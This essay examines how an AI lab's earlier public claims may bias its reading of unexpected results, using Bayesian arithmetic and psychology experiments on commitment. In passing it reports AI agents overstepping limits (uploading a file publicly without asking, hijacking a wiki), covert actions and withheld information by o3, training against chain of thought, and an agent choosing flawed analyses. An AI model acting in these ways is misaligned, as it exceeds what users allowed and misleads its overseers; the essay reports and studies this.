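# How a lab's earlier public claims bias its reading of its own unexpected results

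## Public claims, unexpected results and what counts as bias

AI developers say a great deal in public about their systems, much of it before the systems are widely used. They usually publish a system card with each new model, which reports on the model's tests, abilities and risks. Several of the larger companies have also published a safety framework, which sets out which test results require which safeguards. A model may then do something that a reader of these documents would not have expected. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes one in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) uploaded a file to the public internet, without asking the user, so that it would have an online source to cite.

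The people who interpret a lab's unexpected result are mostly employees of the company that made the earlier claims. They may interpret it fairly, or they may favor whichever reading is consistent with those claims. Outsiders usually see only the conclusion, so they have trouble telling which happened. Psychologists have studied this kind of bias for decades, mostly in students and scientists. The record on AI labs is short, and few cases in it prove that a public claim caused a misreading.

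### Three terms and an example

A *public claim* is a developer's statement to outsiders about what its system does, cannot do or is safeguarded against. An *anomalous result* is an observation that would be unexpected if the public claim were true. A *reassuring explanation* is an explanation of the anomalous result, true or false, under which the public claim still holds.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, provides a simple case. After users complained of worse answers in August and September 2025, it wrote "We never reduce model quality due to demand" and attributed the problem to three infrastructure bugs, as InfoQ (2025) reported. Someone who trusted that public claim would have expected fairly steady quality afterwards. In March 2026 users began complaining again, this time about Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality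 reports*, published that April, Anthropic concedes that it at first found these complaints hard to tell from "normal variation in user feedback". That explanation would have been reassuring but wrong. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes of its own: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and an instruction to keep answers short.

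The corrected account is reassuring too. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and a bug is consistent with that claim. Whether the lower reasoning default is consistent with it is more arguable, because the company chose the default deliberately, to reduce delays, after its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting. Calling an explanation reassuring therefore means only that the lab has a reason to like it, whether or not it is true.

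### Four kinds of claim

What could contradict a claim depends on what sort of claim it is.

Claims about *abilities* concern what a system can or cannot do. One example is the claim that a model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help. One real success disproves a claim that a model cannot do something, however many times it failed before. People therefore tend to argue about whether the success was real, since the network may not have been well defended or a tester may have given too large a hint.

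Claims about *behaviour* describe what a system tends to do, and careful ones include a rate. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that extra training had cut covert actions by its o3 model, such as withholding information that mattered to the task, from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, though rare but serious failures remained. If later runs resemble those tests, a 0.4% rate implies about four covert actions per thousand runs, so a single one does not contradict the claim, but twenty per thousand would be a real surprise. OpenAI has since drawn a related distinction between incidents and properties. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as wanting rules for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models", where misalignment means behaviour at odds with what the developers intended. Behaviour claims are mostly about properties,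 but anomalous results mostly arrive as incidents, so somebody has to decide how many incidents justify revising a claim about a property.

Claims about the lab's own *procedures* concern how it trains, tests and guards its models. A lab might state that it keeps the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) away from the scoring used in training, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that only looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how that can fail. A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the scoring process, and the same error had already affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. Redwood, an AI safety research group, estimates that spotting it in those earlier models should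 have taken a few person-hours. Evidence against a procedural claim is in the lab's own records, so outsiders mostly depend on the lab to find it and report it. "We never intentionally degrade our models" also belongs here, because it concerns the company's conduct rather than the models themselves, and complaints about quality could not refute it on their own.

*Promises* commit the lab to doing something once a threshold is reached, such as adding a safeguard or delaying a release. Safety frameworks consist largely of promises. A test result contradicts a promise only if it is over the threshold and the lab carries on as usual. This puts pressure on the lab's judgment of whether the result was really over the threshold.

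### Why favouring the claim is not yet bias

Hahn and Harris (2014) point out that "bias" means different things to different people, and that in everyday use it implies an *undue* preference. Some preference for a public claim is justified, since a lab with a hundred sound tests behind a claim ought to doubt a single unexpected result.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can show how much doubt is fair. Suppose the evidence so far makes a blunter version of the Claude Code claim, that the assistant works as well as it did at launch, 95% likely, which is odds of 19 to 1. Then a burst of complaints arrives, of a kind ten times more likely if the assistant has got worse than if it has not. This divides the odds by ten, to 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66%. The lab can still reasonably think its claim is more likely true than false.

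Having spoken publicly can distort the sum in two places. It can push up the starting confidence, say to 99%, though the evidence supports only 95%. The same complaints then leave the claim at about 91%. Or it can shrink the weight of the anomaly, so that the lab treats the complaints as only twice as likely if the assistant has got worse, and ends at about 90%. From outside, the two mistakes look almost identical. They come apart if further anomalies arrive, each as strong as the first and independent of it:

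| How the lab reads the evidence | Before | After one anomaly | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly | 95% | 66% | 16% | 2% |
| With inflated starting confidence | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Counting each anomaly as only twice as likely if the claim is false | 95% | 90% | 83% | 70% |

A lab that is overconfident in an earlier claim will correct itself after a few contrary results. Discounting those results is much worse, because the lab then discounts every piece of evidence that might have corrected its error.

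In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), the psychologist Robert MacCoun drew the same distinction between prior belief and the weight of evidence. He argued that someone who weighs the evidence soundly and combines it properly with a prior reaches a defensible conclusion, even if others disagree with it. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) goes further, with an example in which two people hold opposed views, each with 96% confidence, and the same evidence can increase their disagreement although both follow Bayes' rule exactly. The paper concludes that one cannot call this type of confirmation bias irrational.

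This seems right about strong priors, but it is easy to take too far. A lab may reasonably suspect that an odd result is an artefact, produced by the test or its equipment and not by the property under test. The factor of ten already accounts for that suspicion, and is modest because complaints sometimes accumulate when nothing is wrong. A lab that uses the suspicion again to dismiss the result has counted it twice. A lab also counts it twice if it dismisses the result and then becomes more confident in its claim because the claim survived a challenge.

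MacCoun also accepts that standards of proof can legitimately differ. Suppose a lab thinks leaving a false claim standing is three times as bad as withdrawing a true one. It should withdraw a claim once the chance that it is false passes 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. In the worked example that chance is 34%, so the lab should withdraw the claim. A lab with the opposite priorities would keep it, because its threshold is 75%. The two labs can make different decisions even if they agree that the claim has a 66% chance of being true. MacCoun argues that their priorities justify this difference, but not a disagreement about how strongly the complaints count as evidence. If a lab published its estimate separately from its decision, outsiders could see which of the two they disagreed with.

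### Rival explanations of a misreading

If a lab misreads an unexpected result in favor of its earlier claim, the cause may be *commitment pressure*, the pull to read or report evidence so that it agrees with a position already stated. Laboratory experiments give some reason to expect this, and MacCoun suggests that motivation may act more strongly when researchers resist reconsidering positions they have publicly endorsed than when they first evaluate evidence. But at least four other things could produce the same misreading.

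One other explanation is deliberate concealment, in which people at the lab read the result correctly and said something else. Another is money or legal risk, which would have the same effect at a lab that had never made a claim. The law can also make silence easier. Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, though the EU's AI Act might. Outsiders tend to suspect motives like these early, and MacCoun advises some caution. He was surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists sponsored by tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer.

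A lab can also misread a result because the information never reached the people judging it. In the Claude Code case, an unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the deletion bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build. Another possible cause is ordinary error, which happens in any large organisation. Redwood speculates that the chain-of-thought failures occurred because many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody had the job of checking all of them.

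These explanations can be true together. Four sorts of evidence help to separate them, none of them decisive alone.

If a lab's mistakes are unbiased, some should favor its public claim and others should count against it. If each direction is equally likely, six independent misreadings would all favor the claim about once in 64 times. The count is fair only if it includes the times the lab wrongly doubted itself, which seldom make the news. A one-sided record also fits commercial interest or concealment as well as it fits pressure to stand by the claim. To separate that pressure from commercial interest, one could compare equally embarrassing anomalies, some on subjects where the lab had made a claim and some not. Commercial interest predicts the same resistance to both, while commitment predicts more resistance where the lab had made a claim.

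Asymmetric scrutiny means checking results that contradict a claim harder than results that support it. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, explains that an analyst with a strong prior and an analyst fishing for a favoured answer can reach the same conclusion and differ only in their steps, so one has to examine the checking itself. Yang gave AI agents synthetic medical records in which the correct analysis showed that an exposure caused cancer and a flawed analysis could hide it. One agent, GLM-5.2, chose the flawed analysis in 40% of runs when the exposure was labelled alcohol and in 72% when it was labelled COVID-19 vaccination. In a second set of records, where the flawed analysis created a false harm, GLM-5.2 chose it in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs. A settled view of how to analyse vaccines would not produce this reversal. Yang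 calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, and one of the four agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, never settled on the flawed analysis in either set.

Kunda (1990) recounts the same problem in research on people, where critics in the 1970s argued that prior beliefs could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning. *The Fake News Effect* (2020), an economics experiment, avoids the problem by using messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. Participants hear that the answer to a question lies above or below their own median guess. They thought the two equally likely, so they have no reason to trust one message more than the other, and any difference in trust points to motive. Real incidents at a lab are never so balanced, so the evidence left for judging bias is the record of who checked what.

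If outsiders with no interest in the answer make the same mistake with the same data, the data were probably hard to read. If they don't, the lab's position may have caused the mistake, though MacCoun notes that disagreement between judges cannot show which of them is wrong. Studies of bias can also be mistaken. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) asked 158 researchers in 71 teams for their position on immigration policy, had them analyse the same data, and reported that ideology influenced the findings. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) found that this result depended on a coding error, which had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

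Internal messages and drafts from the time are the best evidence of whether a lab concealed something, because they can show what people believed when they wrote the public account. They can also show that a warning never left the team that raised it. Commitment pressure would be harder to detect in these documents, but one sign would be a colleague objecting to a finding because the company has already said otherwise. Outsiders rarely get to read such documents without a lawsuit, a regulator or a leak.

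### The path of an anomalous result

The process starts before there is any result, when the lab words its claim and so determines what could contradict it. Someone then has to notice something odd and write it down, preferably before anyone has explained it, because people who already have an explanation tend to record what fits. The lab checks whether the result is real or an artefact and, if it is real, looks for a cause. A reassuring explanation needs a test that it could fail. Someone also has to choose who does this work, and the obvious candidates are often the people who wrote the claim. The lab's eventual *first statement* to outsiders is a new public claim that creates its own commitment pressure, and the lab has to correct it if it is wrong.

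A result can be lost at any of these points. OpenAI's September 2026 framework covers tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, so it applies once someone has recognised a case as misalignment. In a report carried by ABC News, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but "internal and voluntary".

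## What experiments show about people who have stated a position

A lab that reads an odd result in favour of its own claim may simply believe the claim. To isolate the pressure that comes from having stated a position, an experimenter has to hold people's beliefs constant and vary only whether they have stated them, or to whom. Few experiments do this. Most vary something related, such as who made a decision or who is watching, and the results depend on which of these is varied.

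### Writing a judgment down

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave 101 psychology students at New York University a task borrowed from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Each student had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, which people working alone almost never get wrong. Each student did two series of 18 trials. On 12 trials in each series, the student first heard three other people, all secretly working for the experimenters, agree on a plainly wrong answer, which gave the student 24 chances in total to copy a mistake. In an anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel.

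Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned the others'. Deutsch and Gerard varied what became of the writing and counted how often each student then went along with the group's mistake:

| What the student did first | Average errors, anonymous | Average errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each trial | 3.90 | not tried |
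| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet and handed it in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Even the pad, which nobody else would read, cut errors by about a third, and a lasting record cut them by more than three-quarters. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that the pad worked partly by stopping students from misremembering what they had thought before the others answered.

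The unsigned sheet, which no one collected, worked as well as the signed one, and slightly better face to face, so the extra drop may not be due to an audience. Deutsch and Gerard's hunch is that anything written indelibly feels as if other people can see it. That may be right, but the results fit equally well with the idea that a lasting record is enough by itself. With only 11 to 13 students in each group, the experiment is good evidence that a written judgment is harder to abandon, but weak evidence that publicity makes it harder still.

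The students who stuck to their answers also scored better, because their first judgment was nearly always correct and the opposing evidence was false. Deutsch and Gerard argued that commitment can protect a person's own judgment against a group.

Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, studied the opposite case, in which the later information was useful. Participants who were asked to write down an initial estimate before more information arrived ended up with substantially less accurate beliefs than those who had written nothing. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to an internal desire to act consistently, which would affect people even without an audience.

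This experiment comes closest to answering the question directly, because the groups differed in whether they were asked to write something down. However, people who have to give a number must settle on one, and they may then believe it more firmly than the vague impression it replaced. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from a stronger belief rather than from loyalty to a stated one. A company runs a similar risk when it summarizes mixed test results in one confident sentence in a system card.

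### Responsibility for a failing choice

Most research on commitment is about decisions rather than statements. Its central idea is *escalation of commitment*, which means putting more into a chosen course of action after evidence that it is failing.

The idea goes back to the organisational psychologist Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Staw had 240 business students play an executive at a company with falling earnings. The company had an extra $10 million in development money for one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Half the students chose the division themselves, and the other half read that somebody else had chosen it. All then saw five years of results in which the funded division had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

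In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. In the other three conditions, where someone else had made the choice, the division had done well, or both, the previously funded division got between $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their earlier decision, which would look right if the division recovered.

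Staw's famous result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated his scenario in Polish. They recruited 425 people and analysed 365, after excluding those who had rushed or taken far too long. Participants gave somewhat more money to divisions that were doing well. Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of having made that choice and seen it fail (p = 0.70). If responsibility had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large most of the time.

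Białek and colleagues' sample was 50% larger than Staw's, but their study was less decisive than that suggests. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between two halves of the whole sample. Staw's effect concerns only the participants whose division had failed, about half the total, and among them the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is closer to 0.4 standard deviations.

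Białek and colleagues also dropped a step in which Staw had asked the students who chose for themselves to justify the choice briefly in writing. They did so because justification is not part of Staw's hypothesis, and because explaining a choice might improve people's memory of the material. This simplification is sensible for most purposes, but it removes the one part of the procedure that resembles a public claim. If the written justification caused the effect in 1976, a replication without it should fail, and the failure would show only that choosing has little effect by itself.

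A later experiment counts against that defence. In *Pride before the fall*, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017) gave 121 students in Amsterdam a very similar task, in private, and asked them to explain their decision in writing after each round. The division they chose always failed. On average, the students gave it €10.5 million of the next €20 million, which is not significantly different from an even split and is unlike the $13 million in Staw's experiment. The test is indirect, because it had no comparison group who had inherited the choice.

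*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw from a preregistered study, meaning the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page, which does not yet include the 2025 work, lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. According to Białek and colleagues, researchers in older attempts found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing ones, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. Responsibility probably makes some people keep investing in a failing choice in some settings, but how much and in which settings is unclear.

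Even where the effect appears, part of what Staw called self-justification may be ordinary confidence in an option that the person liked from the start. Participants who chose a division presumably picked the one they thought better, while many who inherited a decision would have picked the other. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) cites earlier work by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues on this point. People who did not make the choice show no systematic preference for the chosen option, and preference by itself can raise later investment.

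The underlying theory is also in doubt. Staw drew on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their conduct clashes with their beliefs. In the standard experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will shift their opinion more than those who feel they had no choice. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses a replication in which free choice made no significant difference. Both groups became less hostile to the position they had defended than people who wrote on a neutral subject. Responsibility therefore mattered less than the theory predicts, but arguing for a position affected people's opinions even when they felt they had no choice.

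In 2012 Sleesman and colleagues pooled the research on escalation in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Ronay and colleagues quote them as saying that a strong threat to the decision maker's ego is among the most powerful drivers of escalation, and that the wish to save face appears to be a strong force. Most of this literature relies on personal responsibility as its variable, and Schultze and colleagues say that studies usually find higher reinvestment by responsible people. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) notes that Sleesman's team found relatively little experimental work on reputation and similar social incentives, and thought researchers had neglected them. The meta-analysis therefore provides more evidence about people protecting their self-image than about people protecting a public position.

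### Reading the evidence, as opposed to acting on it

Someone can know that a project is failing and still put money into it. For a lab's unexpected result, it matters more whether commitment changes how people read the evidence. Schultze and colleagues tested this in four experiments at the University of Göttingen by adding a stage to Staw's design. After the bad news, and before deciding whether to invest more, participants could get extra information, some of it in favour of carrying on and some in favour of stopping.

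Schultze and colleagues expected that people responsible for a failed choice would not *look for* more support for it than people who had inherited it, and they found this in three experiments. An influential 1987 study by Conlon and Parks had suggested otherwise, but they argue that its materials had a flaw, and a repeat with many more participants did not reproduce its result.

In the last two experiments, people responsible for the failing choice were biased in how they *judged* the information. Their evaluations favoured reinvestment, which partly explained their greater willingness to reinvest. In the final experiment, the researchers supplied the information and varied its quality to test the link between evaluation and investment more directly.

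Schultze and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. People who want to be fair can easily check that they have read as many critical reports as favourable ones, but it is much harder to notice that they have found more faults in the critical ones. Unwelcome information attracts attention at once, closer attention exposes more weaknesses, and readers may be unaware that they looked harder. This asymmetric scrutiny doesn't require anyone to avoid bad news. A lab could run every test its critics ask for and still discount the results that go against it.

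Jonas and colleagues (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, found that people who had made a preliminary decision preferred information that supported it. The preference was stronger when they chose and read items one at a time than when they selected all their items from a list at once. The researchers attribute the difference to increased commitment, because choosing one item at a time keeps a person's attention on the decision.

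The two sets of findings may be compatible. Participants in Göttingen had already lost money, and Schultze and colleagues cite earlier research in which the preference for supporting information weakened or reversed as losses grew. If that is right, people search most selectively before anything has visibly gone wrong. A lab would then be most likely to miss contrary evidence during routine testing, and most likely to misjudge it after an incident has forced everyone to look at it.

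### Being watched

Dorison and colleagues ran the largest direct test of whether an audience makes people persist. Participants considered a company that had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one, and chose whether to spend the remaining money or stop. Some knew that another person would see their choice and could reward them for it, while others knew that nobody would see it. Among 1,589 participants, the odds of carrying on were 1.05 times as high in public as in private, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.32. This interval is compatible with no effect or a modest one in either direction, but not with a large one.

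The same team found that audiences reward persistence. In a separate experiment, 429 people rated a chief executive who finished the inferior product about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence than one who cut the losses. The difference in ratings of ability was much smaller. In another experiment, with 602 participants, observers entrusted 29% more money to someone who had persisted. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) likewise report that people value consistency in others, who anticipate this.

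It is odd that people don't respond more to an incentive this clear. Dorison and colleagues suggest that decision makers may have absorbed other people's expectations so thoroughly that they follow them even when alone. That would fit Deutsch and Gerard's results with unsigned sheets. But the explanation is hard to test, because it predicts that people will behave the same in public and in private, and we would also see that if reputation had no influence.

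Ronay and colleagues offer another possibility, that an audience affects only some people. They measured overconfidence as people's confidence in their answers to a general-knowledge quiz, adjusted for accuracy. In their first study, 105 students made three investment decisions, expecting to justify them afterwards to a small group they had just met. By the third round, a €1,000 investment had an expected return of only €860, and average willingness to invest had fallen from 76% to 27%. More confident students remained more willing than the others. In the private version, with 121 students and a different task, more confident students were less likely to persist.

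Because the tasks differed, that comparison could not isolate the audience's effect. Two further studies, with 108 and 380 participants, varied the setting experimentally. Across all four studies, overconfidence was associated with persistence in public but not in private. An audience could therefore have almost no effect on average, as in Dorison's experiment, and still affect the people who are surest of themselves. They may also be the most inclined to make strong public claims, though these studies did not test that.

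None of these experiments quite matches a lab's situation. Dorison's participants had an audience when they decided what to do about a failing product, but they had not already told that audience the product would succeed.

### Analysts with a forecast on record

Stock analysts have done this. Sell-side analysts work for brokerages, publish forecasts of companies' earnings and revise them as results come in. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, Beshears and Milkman (2011) studied earnings forecasts from January 1990 to March 2008. The data covered about 6,200 analysts and 3,500 companies, according to Time's *Stubborn About Stocks*.

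One study compared analysts whose forecasts had been close to the consensus (the median forecast) with analysts whose forecasts had differed from it in what proved to be the wrong direction. In the study's example, two analysts cover the same company. Analyst B agrees with the consensus and expects earnings of $1.00 a share for the first quarter and $4.00 for the year. Analyst A is more optimistic, at $1.10 and $4.40. The company then reports $0.90. Both must lower their forecasts for the year by the amount they have just missed, $0.10 for B and $0.20 for A. The relevant measure is how far they also change their forecasts for the remaining three quarters. B lowers hers by six cents, from $3.00 to $2.94. A, who missed by more, lowers hers by one cent, from $3.30 to $3.29.

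These figures are invented for illustration, but the real forecasts showed the same pattern. Beshears and Milkman controlled for the size of each analyst's error. They also compared each analyst's forecasts for a company with that analyst's other forecasts for it, so the result isn't just that some analysts are naturally stubborn.

Beshears and Milkman tested whether analysts who stuck to mistaken outlying forecasts knew something that other analysts did not. They calculated what these analysts would have predicted if they had responded to the surprise as consensus analysts did. The hypothetical forecasts were more accurate on average than the real ones, and responding even more strongly would have improved them further. Analysts who stuck to mistaken outlying forecasts were also less likely to earn a high place on *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual "All-America" team, even allowing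 for their general accuracy. The magazine chooses the team by surveying analysts' clients, and membership is a good predictor of pay. Commercial interest, one of the main rival explanations for a lab's misreadings, therefore seems unable to explain this case.

This is the best field evidence that professionals under-react to facts that contradict a position they have published. It is weaker evidence of why they do, because all the forecasts were public and there is no private group to compare them with. Beshears and Milkman's explanation is that analysts who disagree with their peers put extra time and energy into supporting their view and are then reluctant to give it up. That could happen even if the forecasts were never published. Overconfidence could also explain the result, since an analyst who departs from the consensus may start out too sure of the forecast and then weigh the earnings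 report fairly.

Beshears and Milkman describe a smaller field study, published by F. David Schoorman in 1988, of supervisors in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had supported hiring or promoting someone later rated that person's work more highly than other supervisors did, while those who had opposed the decision and lost rated the person's work lower. Overconfidence, or at least optimism, therefore seems less sufficient as an explanation, because general optimism about new staff would raise every rating. However, the supervisors may have taken their original positions because of something they had really noticed about the candidate.

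### When people do change their minds

Evidence from psychologists counts against a strong commitment effect. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid and colleagues asked research psychologists how strongly they believed in particular findings before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists revised their beliefs about as much as they had said they would. They did not become more critical of a replication when criticism would have protected their existing beliefs. McDiarmid's team also found no evidence that personal investment in a finding made people revise less.

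The psychologists revised their beliefs less than they should have under a Bayesian model that assumes they trusted the replications. If researchers with no stake in a finding also revise their beliefs too little, a lab that does the same is not necessarily under pressure to stand by its earlier claims.

Conditions in this study made it unusually easy for the psychologists to accept unwelcome results. Large replication projects settle their methods in advance, which leaves less room to dismiss such a result as an artefact. The psychologists were answering a survey, and no product or release depended on their answers. They had also predicted how they would respond to the results, which may have made it easier to follow through. An engineer looking at one strange log has none of these advantages. Even so, McDiarmid's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people whose work depends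 on a claim can't fairly assess evidence against it.

Research on accountability helps explain when they can. Accountability here means expecting to have to justify one's views to somebody. In 1989 the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their thoughts on controversial political issues. They varied whether participants expected to justify their views to another person, what participants knew about that person's politics, and whether participants stated their position before or after setting out their thoughts.

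When people expected to have to explain their views, the effect on their thinking depended on whether they had already stated a position. Those who had not, and who did not know what their audience thought, became more self-critical, considering more sides of the issue and anticipating objections. If they did know what the audience thought, they tended to move towards its view, which takes less effort. People who had already stated a position spent most of their effort defending it.

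In an earlier experiment, published in 1983, Tetlock had participants read about a criminal case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Normally the evidence they read first influenced them more than the evidence they read later. This difference disappeared among people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained among those who learned this only after reading. This suggests that the warning changed how people took in the evidence but could not correct an impression they had already formed.

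Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this literature in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they need to be unaware of what the audience wants to hear. The audience needs to be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached a conclusion than in the conclusion itself.

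These findings support an argument for public commitments. A lab that knows it must publish its reasoning, to readers who can follow it, has a reason to test a claim properly before making it. A lab that never said anything definite would avoid the pressure to stay consistent with its claims, but would also lose this incentive. The argument works best for commitments about method, because a lab that has said publicly how it will judge a certain kind of result feels pressure to judge it that way, while a lab that has said what the result will be feels pressure to reach that answer.

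Once a lab has published a claim, it is in much the same position as Tetlock's participants who had already stated their view. Outside pressure to explain an anomaly may then make the lab better at defending its claim without making it investigate the anomaly any better. But its staff may still have no opinion about what caused the anomaly, and on that narrower question they could be as open-minded as Tetlock's uncommitted participants, provided that nobody has announced an answer.

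### From one person to a company

In nearly all these experiments, the same person forms a view, commits to it and then sees the contrary evidence. At a lab, a researcher may write a claim in the system card, an executive may repeat it to journalists, and an engineer who did neither may find the log that contradicts it. The results on stock analysts apply fairly directly to the researcher but much less well to the engineer.

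If Staw was right, the engineer should be less prone to escalate, because Staw's participants did not escalate when the failing choice was someone else's. That would be a reason to give anomalies to people who had no part in the claim. The support for this is thin, because the replication in FORRT's record that tested whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, had mixed results. Commitment may also pass from one person to another. Białek and colleagues cite research by Christopher Olivola in which people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. Białek and colleagues considered whether their own participants had adopted a predecessor's choice in this way, and decided they had not, since the failing divisions got less money.

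The essay experiment that Sleegers and colleagues discuss suggests that people can move towards a position they have argued for even if they had little choice about arguing for it. A communications officer told to defend the company's claim in writing might therefore come to find it more convincing.

The engineer's main problem is probably conformity. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that uncommitted people drift towards the known views of whoever they must answer to, and everyone at a company knows what it has said in public. In the part of their experiment that most resembles a workplace, Deutsch and Gerard told anonymous students that they belonged to a group and that the five most accurate groups out of twenty would win theatre tickets. Every mistake counted against the group, so the students had good reason to trust their own eyes. They nevertheless copied an average of 12.47 wrong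 answers, against 5.92 among students who had no group. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling obligated to the others, but none of the students without a group did.

Information also changes as it moves through a company. Beshears and Milkman cite a 1982 study by Caldwell and O'Reilly, who found that people who have chosen a course of action filter later information so that the choice looks wiser, both to themselves and to others. An executive who receives a filtered report may sincerely repeat the old claim. From outside, this would look just like an executive defending a position. But an executive who is defending a position needs someone independent to judge the evidence, while one who has been reading filtered reports needs to see the original logs.

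The executive's incentives also differ from the engineer's. The observers in Dorison's experiments placed more trust in people who stuck to a course of action, and at a company much of that trust would go to whoever speaks for it. The engineer gets little of this benefit and has to keep working with the colleagues whose claim is in doubt. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with written answers suggests that the engineer could gain some protection by recording a reading of the log before hearing anyone else's. A lasting note cut conformity by more than three-quarters among students who answered anonymously and were not part of a group. They did not test this on the students who were competing for theatre tickets, so it is uncertain how much a note would help someone whose colleagues all have a stake in the answer.

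## Wording a claim so that a later result can contradict it

An engineer can compare their reading of a strange log with the company's public claim only if the claim is definite enough to be wrong. Suppose a developer says that its coding assistant "respects the limits users set". A user asks the assistant to tidy one folder, and it deletes a file in another. The developer could reply that the user never mentioned the other folder and so set no limit, that "respects" meant "usually respects", or that an accident isn't disrespect. None of these answers requires lying, but the developer chooses what the claim means after finding out which meaning would keep it true.

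If the assistant had stayed in its folder, the developer would probably have counted the run as support for the claim. That is inconsistent with Bayes' rule, under which a run without a deletion can raise confidence in the claim only if a deletion would lower it.

Outsiders can test whether a claim is vague before any unexpected result appears by asking several people with no stake in it to each list results that would contradict it. If the lists differ widely, the claim is vague. After an unexpected result, a definition that appears in none of the developer's earlier documents also suggests that the claim was vague.

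### A claim with a number in it

The same imaginary developer could have published this instead:

> We gave version 4 of the assistant 300 different tidying tasks, each limited to one folder. It never deleted a file outside that folder. We estimate that it deletes an outside file in fewer than about 1% of such tasks. In March we will run 50 new tasks, written in the same way. If it does so in three or more of them, we will withdraw this claim and publish the logs.

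The 1% is roughly the highest failure rate that would still give the assistant a 5% chance of a clean record. An assistant that failed on 1% of tasks would get through all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely. The developer can therefore say "below about 1%" at 95% confidence, meaning that a worse assistant would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. This is different from a 95% probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what was known beforehand. For a test with no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit, so after 30 clean runs the developer could claim only "below about 10%".

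The trigger of three failures comes from a similar calculation. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, 50 new tasks would produce at least one failure about 39% of the time, at least two about 9% of the time, and at least three about 1.4% of the time. A developer who promised to withdraw the claim after a single failure would therefore often withdraw a true claim.

Fixing the number beforehand matters because, after three failures, the developer could otherwise add the new runs to the old ones and report three failures in 350, or 0.86%, which still sounds like "below 1%". The arithmetic is right, but at the same 95% confidence these results support only "below about 2.2%". Even one failure in the new runs would raise the limit to about 1.35%, so the developer should revise the published figure well before it has to withdraw the claim.

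This trigger protects a true claim much better than it catches a false one. The table compares it with a larger and more expensive check, in which the developer runs 300 new tasks and withdraws the claim after eight failures:

| True failure rate | Chance of three or more failures in 50 runs | Chance of eight or more failures in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 5% | 46% | 98% |
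| 10% | 89% | over 99.9% |

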